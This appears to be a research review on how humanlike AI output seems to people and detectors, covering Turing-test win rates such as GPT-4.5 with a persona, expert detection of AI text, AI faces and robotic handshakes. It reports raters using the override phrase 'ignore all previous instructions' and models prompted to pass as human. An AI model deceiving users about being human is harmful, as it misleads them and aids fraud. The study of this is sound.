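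People and classifiers also disagreed about which machines were good imitators. When two copies of the chatbot Blenderbot talked to each other, raters called them human 67 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for real people talking to each other. Yet Blenderbot was the easiest of the chatbots for the classifier to detect. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch in Japanese public comments. A classifier that counted function words and phrase patterns was 99.8 per cent accurate, while 403 members of the public had only limited success. OpenAI's o1 misled them more than the older GPT-4o did, although on most measures o1's style was no closer to human writing. A rising score may therefore mean only that a machine's output shows fewer of the signs that people look for.

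The eye-movement task shows that a score near chance can mean little when raters do not know what to look for. As a check, Zhang and colleagues placed the same eye movements over different pictures, and raters' accuracy was exactly 50 per cent. Raters could recognise only obvious faults, such as a gaze that never left one random point, which they caught 82 per cent of the time. But a classifier reached about 80 per cent in the main task using only the first ten places where the eyes came to rest.

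The comparison was uneven because the classifiers had learnt from many labelled examples and most raters had seen none. When Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on as few examples as they gave to raters in a separate experiment with feedback, people did better at captions and colours, and about equally well at conversation. The classifiers still did better in the other three tasks. ChatGPT, which had no special training as a judge, beat people in all three vision tasks but was nearly ten points worse than people at captions. Simple programs are therefore not always better judges than people. But a classifier's success on new examples still shows that the responses contained a difference, because even heavy training cannot help it find one that does not exist.

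Zhang and colleagues also report that how well a system imitated people had little to do with its performance on ordinary benchmarks. They tested this most directly with captions, where standard scores measure how closely a caption matches reference captions written by people. A system called GIT scored higher than one called BLIP, but BLIP imitated people better. The two kinds of score can differ because people make mistakes and have particular interests. If a dog is half hidden and most people take it for a wolf, a machine that answers "dog" is correct but less humanlike. In the object task, however, the system that best fooled the raters also had outstanding benchmark scores.

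### Can practised raters tell?

Many studies have concluded that people cannot recognise AI-generated text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged personal profiles and were right about 50 to 52 per cent of the time. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people gave human and machine news texts almost identical ratings, regardless of which of six language models had written the machine text. These results describe typical participants with little or no practice, and several recent studies have looked for better raters.

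Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to label articles of up to 1,000 words as human or AI. Four of the first five raters used language models rarely, or never for writing. They labelled 57 per cent of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52 per cent of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with experience similar to the fifth rater's, and they did nearly as well. Together, the five experienced raters recognised 93 per cent of the AI articles and mislabelled about 4 per cent of the human ones, a d′ of more than 3.

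The majority vote of these five experts misclassified only one of 300 articles over five rounds. The experts had received no training or feedback. In some rounds, the researchers tried to disguise the AI articles by paraphrasing them or by telling the model to avoid the clues the experts had listed.

The inexperienced raters were almost as confident as the experts but used the wrong clues. They took any unusual or "fancy" word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words the models overused. The inexperienced raters also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when in fact the machines wrote more grammatically.

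Five people are a small sample, and a majority vote hides individual failures. One expert recognised only 17 per cent of the articles by o1-Pro, a newer model, and none of the disguised ones, because this rater took slang and contractions as signs of a human author. Even so, five experts are enough to disprove the claim that nobody could tell these articles apart.

Other studies suggest that ordinary raters can improve quickly. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts and asked which one a human had written. One group received no feedback and was right 55.4 per cent of the time. The other was told the correct answer after each pair and was right 65.1 per cent of the time, over only 17 scored pairs. Some people without feedback were repeatedly wrong, apparently because they stuck to a mistaken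 rule. When people in the no-feedback group were most confident, they were right less than half the time. Zhang and colleagues, however, found only small gains from feedback in their six tasks, none of them statistically significant.

People can know a subject well without knowing how AI writes about it. In *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026), eight urologists read 60 abstracts describing 15 studies in their own field, with one human and three AI versions for each study. They correctly identified 49.3 per cent of the AI abstracts and 62.4 per cent of the human ones. They called Claude's abstracts human 60 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the real ones, but GPT-5.5's only 43 per cent of the time. Their confidence did not predict their accuracy, and they agreed with each other no more than expected by chance. By contrast, in *Does AI-Generated Scientific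 Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader correctly judged whether a person or Claude had written the introduction to a research article in 108 of 120 cases. The longer text may have helped, and this reader may be unusual.

Experience with chatbots does not always help. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, asked 50 students to read transcripts of Turing tests and found no link between the students' accuracy and how much they said they used or knew about language models. The chats were short, and the researchers had told some of the machines to use slang and make spelling mistakes, which may have hidden the habits that frequent users know. Self-reported chatbot use is also a much cruder measure of experience than editing chatbot prose for a living. In a study of images rather than text, *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination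 of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that people with an exceptional memory for faces were better than others at spotting artificial ones.

"People cannot tell" is therefore a claim about particular people judging particular material at a particular time. Such a result can go out of date quickly, as tests of machine judges show. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave the same 860 documents to 72 language models and asked who had written the words. Accuracy was 55 per cent for GPT-4o, from 2024, 75 per cent for GPT-5.2, from 2025, and 94 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026. Someone who tested only GPT-4o might have concluded that the documents contained almost no evidence of their source.

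### When unnoticed differences matter

A developer may not care whether a classifier or five unusual people can detect a machine. The difference might seem to have no practical importance if the machine's ordinary users never notice it.

This is a good argument when the purpose depends on what ordinary people believe. A fraudster has to fool the person who reads the message, so a study of the risk of fraud should test people like the likely victims. Rathi and colleagues make a similar point about social media, where many more people read a conversation than take part in it. A computer-controlled player in a game needs to convince only the other players, so a statistical oddity in its movements does no harm if none of them can see it.

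Even then, the raters need to resemble the people who will encounter the machine, and the conditions need to be similar. Participants in an experiment know they are looking for a machine, while the target of a fraud may not suspect one. An imitation that works today may also fail once people learn to recognise its patterns.

A difference can affect people even if they do not recognise it as a sign of a machine. For example, the participants who held Ivanova and colleagues' motorised handle felt that the robot partner was more predictable than a person, but their answers to the human-or-robot question did not show it.

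A score at chance by ordinary people does not show that a program would also fail to detect AI text. A publisher can run a detector on a manuscript that has fooled every editor. In one of Desai and colleagues' tests, the best-performing general model, Gemini 4 Carbon, wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written documents as AI and caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-generated texts.

A score at chance can also mislead when a machine stands in for people in a simulation. Suppose simulated drivers always leave a gap a quarter of a second longer than real drivers. Someone watching a recording would probably see nothing wrong. But a self-driving car tested among these drivers will meet fewer tight gaps than on a real road, so engineers may conclude that it is safer than it is.

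Researchers who use a language model in place of human participants face the same problem. In the colour task, Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier did better than chance from the colour names alone. They suggest that it had detected the long tail of rare answers that people give. No single answer would look odd to a rater, but a study of how people name colours would get the wrong result if those rare answers were missing.

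## When raters pick the machine more often than the person

No machine can average more than 50 per cent in a forced choice against the best possible rater, but ordinary raters sometimes pick a machine much more often. The clearest example is in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the published and enlarged version of the study in which GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games.

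### Six machines and two groups of raters

Jones and Bergen tested 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 paid participants from Prolific, a website that finds people for research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the rater and four as the human partner. As in the earlier version, the rater chatted with a person and a machine for up to five minutes and then answered the identification question. Unsure raters could report that they were guessing. Raters did not learn between rounds whether they had been right. Over 1,023 games, a typical conversation lasted about four minutes and contained eight messages.

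Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with and without a "persona". In both versions, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the rater that it was human. They also gave it recent news and the instructions for human partners. In the persona version, they added instructions to act as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had settled on this character after trying five sets of instructions with seven models. For comparison, they included ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona.

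The table gives the win rates. The last column comes from a later experiment with 15-minute games, which used only online participants.

| Machine | Online participants | Undergraduates | Both groups | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 65% | 45% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 47% | 26% | 38% | – |
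| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% | 28% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25% | 17% | 21% | – |

Both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real person, by a margin too large to be due to chance. LLaMa's 56 per cent is an average of two different results. Online participants picked it clearly more often than the person, while undergraduates picked it slightly less often, a difference that could be due to chance. The undergraduates were better at recognising every machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this was because they had more in common with their human partners, who were fellow students, and could ask about the latest slang or places to eat on campus.

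The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The score therefore reflects both the model and its instructions, which a person had to write. Bergen says in UC San Diego's account of the study that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen do not think this undermines the result, because every program needs instructions of some kind, and a language model without any would reveal that it was an AI.

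Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that chatbots are unlikely to pass because their developers want exceptional and correct answers, while the test rewards average behaviour, including average mistakes. The low scores without a persona fit this argument. Kabbach also allows that developers could train a model to make normal human mistakes, and the persona seems to have moved GPT-4.5 some way in that direction.

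The 15-minute games were a response to the complaint that five minutes is too short. A new group of 205 online participants played 396 games, which nobody could end early, and a typical conversation now had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-5's win rate of 59 per cent was only just above chance by the usual statistical standard. The lower score may be due to the extra time or to the change of model. The win rate of LLaMa, which played in both experiments, fell from 65 to 56 per cent with online participants, but that drop could also be due to chance.

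### Why ELIZA took part

Raters who want to finish quickly may pick a side at random, and if they all did, a machine of any quality would win about 50 per cent of its games. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. It won only 23 per cent of the five-minute games and 17 per cent of the longer ones, so the raters were not all guessing.

These figures also limit how often raters could have guessed. If some raters guessed and all the others recognised ELIZA, it would win half of the guessed games and none of the rest, so a win rate of 23 per cent would mean that raters guessed in 46 per cent of games. The true share was probably lower, because some raters picked ELIZA on purpose.

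Rahimov and colleagues take ELIZA's score as evidence that the experiment was flawed. They point out that raters received no bonus for right answers and took no quiz on the instructions, and that playing both roles may have confused them. Raters also met a different machine in each round, so what they had learnt from one could mislead them about the next.

These objections are reasonable, but guessing moves a win rate towards 50 per cent, not above it. If raters guessed in 46 per cent of GPT-4.5's games, it must have won about 93 per cent of the others to reach 73 per cent overall. A bonus might have made raters think harder and interpret the evidence differently, but carelessness alone would have made the machine's lead look smaller than it was.

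ELIZA is less useful for interpreting scores near 50 per cent because it is so crude that a rater who recognises it might still miss a small difference. Undergraduates picked LLaMa with the persona in 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true win rate from about 36 to 55 per cent. If the true rate were 40 per cent, the raters' sensitivity would be about 0.36, so LLaMa would have been about as easy to recognise as GPT-4 in the 2024 experiment.

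### How a machine can seem more human than a person

Raters cannot compare a machine with people in general, so they have to rely on their own ideas of how a person writes and how an AI writes. Jones and Bergen argue that raters can therefore pick a machine over a real person because it matches what they expect of people, or because it behaves in ways they do not expect of an AI.

Some raters said they had picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic, or because they did not think an AI "would be so rude". GPT-4o is far more capable but was picked no more often, perhaps because it behaved much as raters expected an AI to.

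Raters mostly asked questions that let these expectations strongly influence their verdicts. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Their most common reasons for a verdict concerned the partner's writing style or the flow of the conversation, both of which the persona could change. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the partner to ignore all previous instructions, although this may be because more skilful raters were more likely to try these tactics. They also did well when they took a partner's lack of knowledge as a sign of a human.

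The human partners may not have behaved quite naturally either. Kabbach notes that people in this game compete to seem normal, so they behave as they think a normal person should. A machine instructed to play a suitable character may do this better than a person who has to improvise.

Superficial tricks could fully explain why raters pick the machine more often than the person. Jones and Bergen disagree, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. But people do not know which habits raters look for. If enough raters treat slang as a sign of a human, a partner that reliably uses slang can beat most people, even if the rest of its conversation is only passable.

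### Reversing the answers

GPT-4.5's 73 per cent can count as a failure, although it looks like a very good pass. Jones and Bergen, like Kabbach, describe the Turing test as a test of indistinguishability, which the machine passes if raters cannot tell it from a person. If we reversed all 254 verdicts on GPT-4.5 with the persona, so that the partner each rater rejected counted as the human, 185 of them, or 73 per cent, would be right.

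If GPT-4.5 had imitated people perfectly, reversing the raters' verdicts would have made them right only half the time on average. Reversing them gives 185 right answers out of 254, which guessing would almost never produce, so GPT-4.5 and the people must have behaved differently. The raters responded to the difference but took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the person.

Oddly, the same reasoning implies that the persona made GPT-4.5 easier to distinguish from people. Raters correctly identified the human in 64 per cent of games against GPT-4.5 without the persona. With the persona, reversing their verdicts gives the right answer in 73 per cent of games, which is close to the 77 per cent they got right against ELIZA.

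Nobody told the raters that they were usually wrong, so they could not have known to reverse their own verdicts. But someone who knew the results of earlier games could reverse the verdicts in new ones, which would cut GPT-4.5's win rate to about 27 per cent. A judge who made better use of the conversations could do even better, as the detector GPTZero did with transcripts from these tests.

### People also differ from one another

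Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in how human they seem. If two people competed, one might win more often because of their personality or way of writing, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human. In their view, a machine only needs to seem more human than most people, just as it might write better poems or code than most people.

GPT-4.5 may have resembled an unusually convincing person, since a single person could also have a win rate of 73 per cent. Its score therefore does not show that it did anything a human would not do. How unusual such a person would be depends on how much of the variation in raters' impressions comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose that these impressions follow bell curves. If lasting differences account for half of the variation and the rest changes from game to game, about one person in seven would win at least 73 per cent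 of games against other people. If they account for only a tenth, fewer than one in 200 would. Each participant played the human partner in several games, so the data could help to show which figure is more realistic.

However, a machine that always resembles the same unusual person can still be distinguished from the people in the experiment, most of whom are not like that. The comparison with poetry has the same problem, because someone who writes better poems than almost everyone else can be distinguished from other people by their poems.

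Jones and Bergen also suggest that the human partners might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This would be worth testing, because a machine that imitated such players accurately would win about half of its games against them. The existing result shows that raters found the character convincing, but not that GPT-4.5 accurately copied any real group of people.

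### Artificial faces that looked more real than photographs

Pictures have produced the same effect. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, asked 124 White American adults to judge 100 White faces each, one at a time. Half were photographs of real people, and half came from the image generator StyleGAN2. Participants called 65.9 per cent of the artificial faces human, but only 51.1 per cent of the real ones.

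The participants' sensitivity was −0.49. Miller and colleagues write that they did discriminate between the two kinds of face, "but in the wrong direction". About 43 per cent of their answers were right, so reversing every answer would make about 57 per cent right. Participants who made more mistakes about the artificial faces tended to be more confident about them.

In a reanalysis of an earlier experiment with 315 participants, Miller and colleagues again found that raters judged artificial White faces to be human more often than real ones (69.5 per cent against 52.2 per cent). For other faces, the two rates were almost equal, at 50.5 and 51.3 per cent. About 69 per cent of the faces used to train StyleGAN2 were White. The researchers think this made its White faces especially close to the average face, and therefore more realistic.

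Another 610 participants rated the faces on 14 attributes, without being told that some were artificial, to help find out what had misled people. The artificial faces seemed better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones, and participants in the main experiment had taken all three for signs of a real face. They had been right to suspect attractive and symmetrical faces, but this did not make up for their mistakes. A program that used only the 14 ratings told real faces from artificial ones with 94 per cent accuracy, so people could evidently see the differences but did not know what they meant.

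Studies of other kinds of behaviour have found similar results. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites a study in which people judged a language model's poems to be written by a human more often than they did poems by famous poets. In a driving experiment described in a later section, raters called a driver model human more often than they did a human driver.

Several newer experiments with faces have not found the effect. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) again used White faces, but in greyscale and cropped to hide the hair. Their 54 participants correctly classified about 65 per cent of both the artificial and the real faces. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 people with faces of several ethnicities. The artificial faces came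 from Adobe Firefly, a newer generator. Participants judged 74 per cent of the real faces to be real, but only 43 per cent of the artificial ones, and their sensitivity was 0.85.

People did better still in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), correctly identifying 86 per cent of photographs and 85 per cent of AI portraits. Their accuracy varied by generator, as they recognised 89 per cent of the portraits by Imagen 3 but 80 per cent of those by ChatGPT-4o.

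These experiments differ in too many ways to show why the effect disappeared. They used different generators and faces, and Ivory and colleagues first showed their participants labelled examples. People may also have improved, as *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) suggests that they learn new cues and adjust their expectations as they see more AI images. A correction that works for one set of raters and pictures can fail for another. Reversing the answers would have improved accuracy in Miller and colleagues' experiment, but in Ivory and colleagues' it would have reduced accuracy from 65 to 35 per cent.

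### How to report a score above 50 per cent

Researchers can use a win rate to describe how human a machine seems, or its perceived human-likeness. A score above 50 per cent means that raters found the machine more convincing than the people it competed with, and 80 per cent would be more impressive than 73 per cent.

Researchers can also use a win rate to judge whether a machine is indistinguishable from people. The target is then 50 per cent, and a machine can miss it by scoring above or below it. The table gives both measures for the five-minute games.

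| Machine | Perceived human-likeness (win rate) | Distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 23 points |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 6 points |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 12 points |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 14 points |
| ELIZA | 23% | 27 points |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 29 points |

GPT-4.5 with the persona ranks first for perceived human-likeness but fourth for closeness to 50 per cent, behind the same model without the persona. LLaMa's overall distance of six points from 50 per cent makes it look closer to people than it was, because it was 15 points above with online participants and 5 points below with undergraduates. Researchers should therefore report the distance for each group separately.

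Jones and Bergen use the word "pass" for both measures. They describe the test as one of indistinguishability, but they let a machine pass if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent, even if it is far above. It would be clearer to say that raters picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person, and that its behaviour was therefore distinguishable from a person's.

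*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which describes a Turing test in Finnish, uses a score whose sign shows whether raters were more often right or wrong. It subtracts the number of wrong verdicts from the number of right ones and divides the result by the total, including verdicts of "undecided". A score of 1 means that raters were always right, −1 that they were always wrong, and 0 that they were right and wrong equally often. In 36 games, the final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, which gives 0.03. GPT-4.5's result would be −0.46, clearly below the 0 expected from chance.

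In a yes/no design, researchers can avoid the confusion by reporting how often raters call each source human. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that some studies of faces have already switched from accuracy to this comparison. Miller and colleagues' participants called artificial faces human 66 per cent of the time and real faces human 51 per cent of the time. Reporting only their accuracy of 43 per cent would have hidden this difference and suggested that they were merely bad at the task.

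The purpose of the study should decide which measure matters more. Someone who studies fraud needs to know how human a machine seems to people, because a machine that seems more genuine than a real person is especially dangerous. An engineer who wants simulated people to behave like real ones should aim for a win rate of 50 per cent and treat 73 per cent as a fault in the simulation.

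## Designs that grade imitation instead of passing or failing it

Win rates cluster near 0 and near 50 per cent, so they are little help to an engineer deciding which of three poor robots to develop further. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tackled this problem using handshakes.

### Three ways to grade a handshake

Karniel, Avraham and colleagues (2010), in *One Dimensional Turing-Like Handshake Test for Motor Intelligence*, had two volunteers shake hands through a pair of small robotic arms. Each volunteer moved a stylus up and down while the arm measured the movement and pushed back. One volunteer was the rater, and a computer could take the other's place. The computer used a handshake model, which is a rule that uses the rater's movement and the time to calculate how hard the arm should push. The set-up leaves out grip, warmth and moisture, so a model has to imitate only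 a force.

In each trial, the rater had to say which of two handshakes felt more human-like, which is a forced choice with an identification question. The researchers turned the answers into a "model human-likeness grade" between 0 and 1 and proposed three tests for doing so.

In the Pure test, one handshake comes from the other volunteer and one from the model. If p is the model's win rate, then

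Pure grade = 2p, or 1 if 2p is more than 1.

A model that wins 20 per cent of its trials gets a grade of 0.4. The researchers cap the grade at 1 because they take a human handshake to be the most human by definition. The cap would hide a result like GPT-4.5's, whose win rate of 73 per cent would otherwise give a grade of 1.46. It also lowers the average grade of a perfect imitation to about 0.96 over 80 trials. The imitation's win rate will land above 50 per cent by chance about as often as below, but only the low results affect the grade.

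In the Weighted test, the rater compares mixtures of human and model. The arm pushes with

force = α × human force + (1 − α) × model force,

where α is the human share. One of the two handshakes is a fixed standard, half human and half a reference model. The other mixes the human with the model under test, and its human share varies from 0 to 1 in eight steps. The larger the human share, the more often the rater should pick this mixture. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the choices and find the mixture that the rater picks half of the time. The difference between its human share and the standard's is called the point of subjective equality (PSE), and

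Weighted grade = 0.5 − PSE, kept between 0 and 1.

Suppose a mixture with a human share of 0.3 feels as human as the standard, which has a share of 0.5. The PSE is −0.2 and the grade is 0.7. The mixture matched the standard with a smaller human share, so the model is more human-like than the reference model. A model as human-like as the reference gets 0.5.

The Noise test makes the human worse instead of making the model better. The rater compares the model with a real handshake to which the computer adds irregular shaking, faster than people normally shake hands. The share of noise, β, varies from 0 to 1. As Ben-Gurion University's *A Turing like Handshake Test* explains, the more noise it takes to make the real handshake feel no more human than the model, the less human-like the model is. Here the PSE is the value of β at which the two feel equally human, and

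Noise grade = 1 − PSE.

If it takes 40 per cent noise, the grade is 0.6. (The 2010 paper uses the same formula but attaches the weight to the human force, which would give a perfect model a grade of 0. The group's later work attaches it to the noise.)

Nisky, Avraham and Karniel (2012) simulated all three tests in *Three Alternatives to measure the human-likeness of a handshake model*, which the magazine Nautilus reprinted as *Man or Machine?*. Their simulated rater follows the bell-curve model used earlier, but on a different scale. The rater's impressions average 100 for a human handshake, 40 for the noise and the reference model, and between 50 and 100 for the models under test. The spread of the impressions, σ, represents the rater's confusion.

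The table gives the average grades that follow from these assumptions, ignoring measurement error. The grades also depend on the assumption that human-likeness changes in proportion to the mix, so that an equal mix of a handshake graded 100 and one graded 40 would be graded 70.

| Model's human-likeness | Pure, σ = 10 | Pure, σ = 30 | Weighted | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
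| 60 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 70 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the rater is hardly confused (σ = 10), the Pure test gives the two worst models the same grade. The Noise test spaces all the models evenly. The Weighted test separates the poor models but gives full marks to every model at 70 or above, because these models seem at least as human as the standard without any human help. A better reference model would raise this limit.

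### Mixing helps with poor machines, not with good ones

Nisky and colleagues also used the simulation to find the smallest difference between two models that each test could detect. They simulated experiments with five raters and 80 trials per model, and counted a difference as detectable if the test found it statistically significant in at least 80 per cent of the experiments.

When σ was very small, the Pure test detected nothing because the raters never made a mistake, and the Weighted and Noise tests worked best. From a σ of about 20, the Pure test was the best of the three. It could detect differences larger than about a third of σ, while the Noise test could only detect differences larger than about half of σ. With a σ of 30, two models would have to be 10 points apart for the Pure test to detect the difference, and 15 points apart for the Noise test. The Weighted test was no longer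 good enough once σ passed 25.

Two models only 6 points apart were harder to distinguish. The Noise test could do so at any level of human-likeness if σ was below 15. The Weighted test worked only if σ was below 10 and the models scored below 75. The Pure test worked only if σ was between 5 and 20 and the models scored above 80. None of the tests worked with very confused raters.

Mixing therefore helps at the floor but not at the ceiling, because it works by confusing the rater, and a rater at the ceiling already cannot tell a machine from a person. It also shrinks the difference that researchers are trying to measure. If people lead a model by Δ = 0.2, the model's win rate is 44 per cent. If a human's force replaces half of the model's, the lead falls to 0.1 and the win rate rises to 47 per cent.

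The experiment that followed the simulation shows the floor clearly. Nisky and colleagues tested three very simple models. One behaved like a spring, one behaved like a spring with a shock absorber, and the third pushed in a mixture of gentle rhythms that did not respond to the rater's movements. Each test had five raters, who judged every model 80 times.

In the Pure test, raters almost always recognised the human, so all three models got grades close to 0 and the differences between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). The Weighted test (p = 0.049) and the Noise test (p = 0.015) both found a difference between the models. The spring came last in both, but the rhythmic model came first in the Weighted test and the spring with the shock absorber came first in the Noise test.

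The researchers suggest that human-likeness has more than one dimension. The spring with the shock absorber only responds, which may feel natural to someone who likes to lead a handshake. The rhythmic model leads, which may suit someone who usually follows. Different people took part in each test, so the disagreement may come from differences between the raters. The tests may also measure different things, since a model can feel human alone but not when mixed with a person, or the other way round. With five raters per test, the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Whatever the cause, a single grade can hide a disagreement about what makes a handshake human.

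The group used the Noise test again on better models. In *Toward perceiving robots as humans* (Avraham, Nisky and colleagues, 2012), raters found two models about equally human-like. One recorded the rater's movement and played it back, and the other had learnt from data how people respond. Both did better than a model based on how muscles work. Prasad, Stock-Homburg and Peters (2021), in *Human-Robot Handshaking*, point out that nobody has yet shown how well these tests work on robots more complex than a stylus.

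### What mixing requires

Another advantage of the Noise test is that sharp and poor raters should give a model similar grades, because in the simulation its grades hardly changed with the rater's confusion up to a σ of 40. Win rates depend more on the rater. In the virtual mirror game described earlier, players were right about their partner in 74 per cent of trials on average, but *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents* reports that two players were always right and six were wrong most of the time, so the average describes neither group well. If players had compared the artificial partner with a person whose movements contained more and more noise, a point of equality could have been measured for each player.

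Mixing human and machine behaviour works only if the two can be combined and a larger human share makes the result seem more human. Forces can be added together. Driving is more difficult, because the average of a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right runs into it. There is also no obvious way to combine 40 per cent of a person's reply with 60 per cent of a chatbot's. Noise is easier to add, but researchers have to find noise that makes the behaviour seem less human. Adding typing errors to a message might make it seem more human.

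In *Robot occupations affect the categorization border between human and robot faces*, participants classified blends of human and robot faces as human or robot. The point of subjective equality (PSE), the share of the human photograph at which they gave each answer equally often, shifted with the occupation that the researchers gave the robot. The pictures do not explain the shift, so the participants' criterion for calling a face human must have affected the PSE. A forced choice between two blends would largely avoid this effect.

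A grade still measures how human something seems. *Building a robotic self* criticises the Turing test in general for measuring the human-likeness that people attribute to a machine. Nisky and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported that their robotic partner was human, but performed worse with it than pairs of people did together.

### More behaviour in each trial

Near the ceiling, raters need more evidence. Suppose that each side of a forced choice shows n samples of behaviour instead of one, for example 25 short replies from people and 25 from a machine. The rater forms an impression of every sample and adds them up. If people lead by Δ on one sample, their total leads by nΔ on average. The variances of independent impressions also add up, so the spread of each total is √n. In units of this spread, the lead is nΔ/√n = √n × Δ, and

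win rate = Φ(−√n × Δ/√2).

With Δ = 0.2 and 25 samples, the lead becomes 5 × 0.2 = 1, and the machine's win rate falls from 44 to 24 per cent. The table compares this machine with one that is twice as close to people.

| Samples per side | Win rate, Δ = 0.2 | Win rate, Δ = 0.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 47% | 3 points |
| 9 | 34% | 42% | 8 points |
| 25 | 24% | 36% | 12 points |
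| 100 | 8% | 24% | 16 points |
| 400 | 0.2% | 8% | 8 points |

As the number of samples increases, the difference between the machines grows from 3 points to 16, then shrinks as the poorer one reaches the floor. A perfect imitation still wins 50 per cent of the time, but machines that start just below that ceiling fall further below it.

Unlike extra samples per trial, extra trials measure the win rate more precisely without changing it. In Nisky and colleagues' simulation, extra handshakes narrowed the uncertainty about each grade but did not change the average difference between the grades. Beyond 80 handshakes per model, adding more reduced the uncertainty only slightly.

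The √n rule depends on three assumptions. The samples have to be independent, every sample has to carry the same lead, and the rater has to weigh them all properly. Real samples from one person resemble one another, so a rater with 25 replies from someone unusually stiff mostly learns about that person. If the impressions of any two samples from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the lead becomes

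Δ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

With ρ = 0.1, 25 samples reduce the win rate only to 35 per cent, and no number of samples can bring it below about 33 per cent. Researchers can avoid this limit by taking each sample from a different person and a separate run of the machine, but judges are then asked which set of replies came from people.

A set of samples can also reveal faults that no single sample contains. A chatbot that tells the same joke in every conversation may seem perfectly human in each one, but a rater who sees 25 conversations side by side will notice the repetition. The gain here is larger than √n, because Δ for a single conversation is zero.

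If raters misread the evidence, so that Δ is −0.2, the same 25 samples raise the machine's win rate from 56 to 76 per cent. People may also forget early samples or make up their minds after the first few, so longer conversations are only a rough test of the rule. ELIZA's results fit it fairly well. The conversations in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games had 2.75 times as many messages as those in the five-minute games, so the rule predicts a Δ about 1.7 times as large (√2.75). ELIZA's Δ with online raters was about 1.6 times as large. But LLaMa's score moved towards 50 per cent, which the rule does not predict.

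Prasad and colleagues describe an experiment in which 15 blindfolded people felt a person's hand and the hand of a very realistic robot with soft silicone skin. Eleven guessed correctly at the first attempt. After four attempts, all 15 could tell the hands apart.

### How long does a rater need to look?

Researchers can also limit what raters see and measure how much they need to judge correctly. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) did this with images, using as the grade the shortest viewing time raters needed to tell real from fake. Each image appears for between a tenth of a second and one second, followed by scrambled patterns that prevent an after-image. The rater then says whether the image was real or fake, and is told the right answer.

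Viewing time starts at half a second, then shortens after correct answers and lengthens after mistakes, a procedure known as an adaptive staircase. The goal is to find the viewing time at which a rater is right in about 75 per cent of cases. Raters should need longer when the image generator is better. Each of 30 raters saw three series of 150 images, half of them real.

In a cheaper version, other raters judged 50 real and 50 artificial images without a time limit, and the score was the share they got wrong. The table compares the two versions for four generators trained on 64-pixel-wide photographs of celebrities.

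| Generator | Viewing time needed | Errors without a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 439 ms | 50.7% |
| ProGAN | 364 ms | 40.3% |
| BEGAN | about 100 ms | 10.0% |
| WGAN-GP | about 100 ms | 3.8% |

The timed version could not separate BEGAN from WGAN-GP, because raters recognised both models' faces as fake so quickly that both scored the shortest time the researchers allowed. The version without a time limit did separate them, but it reached a floor with harder subjects, where three sets of artificial baseball players fooled raters in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases.

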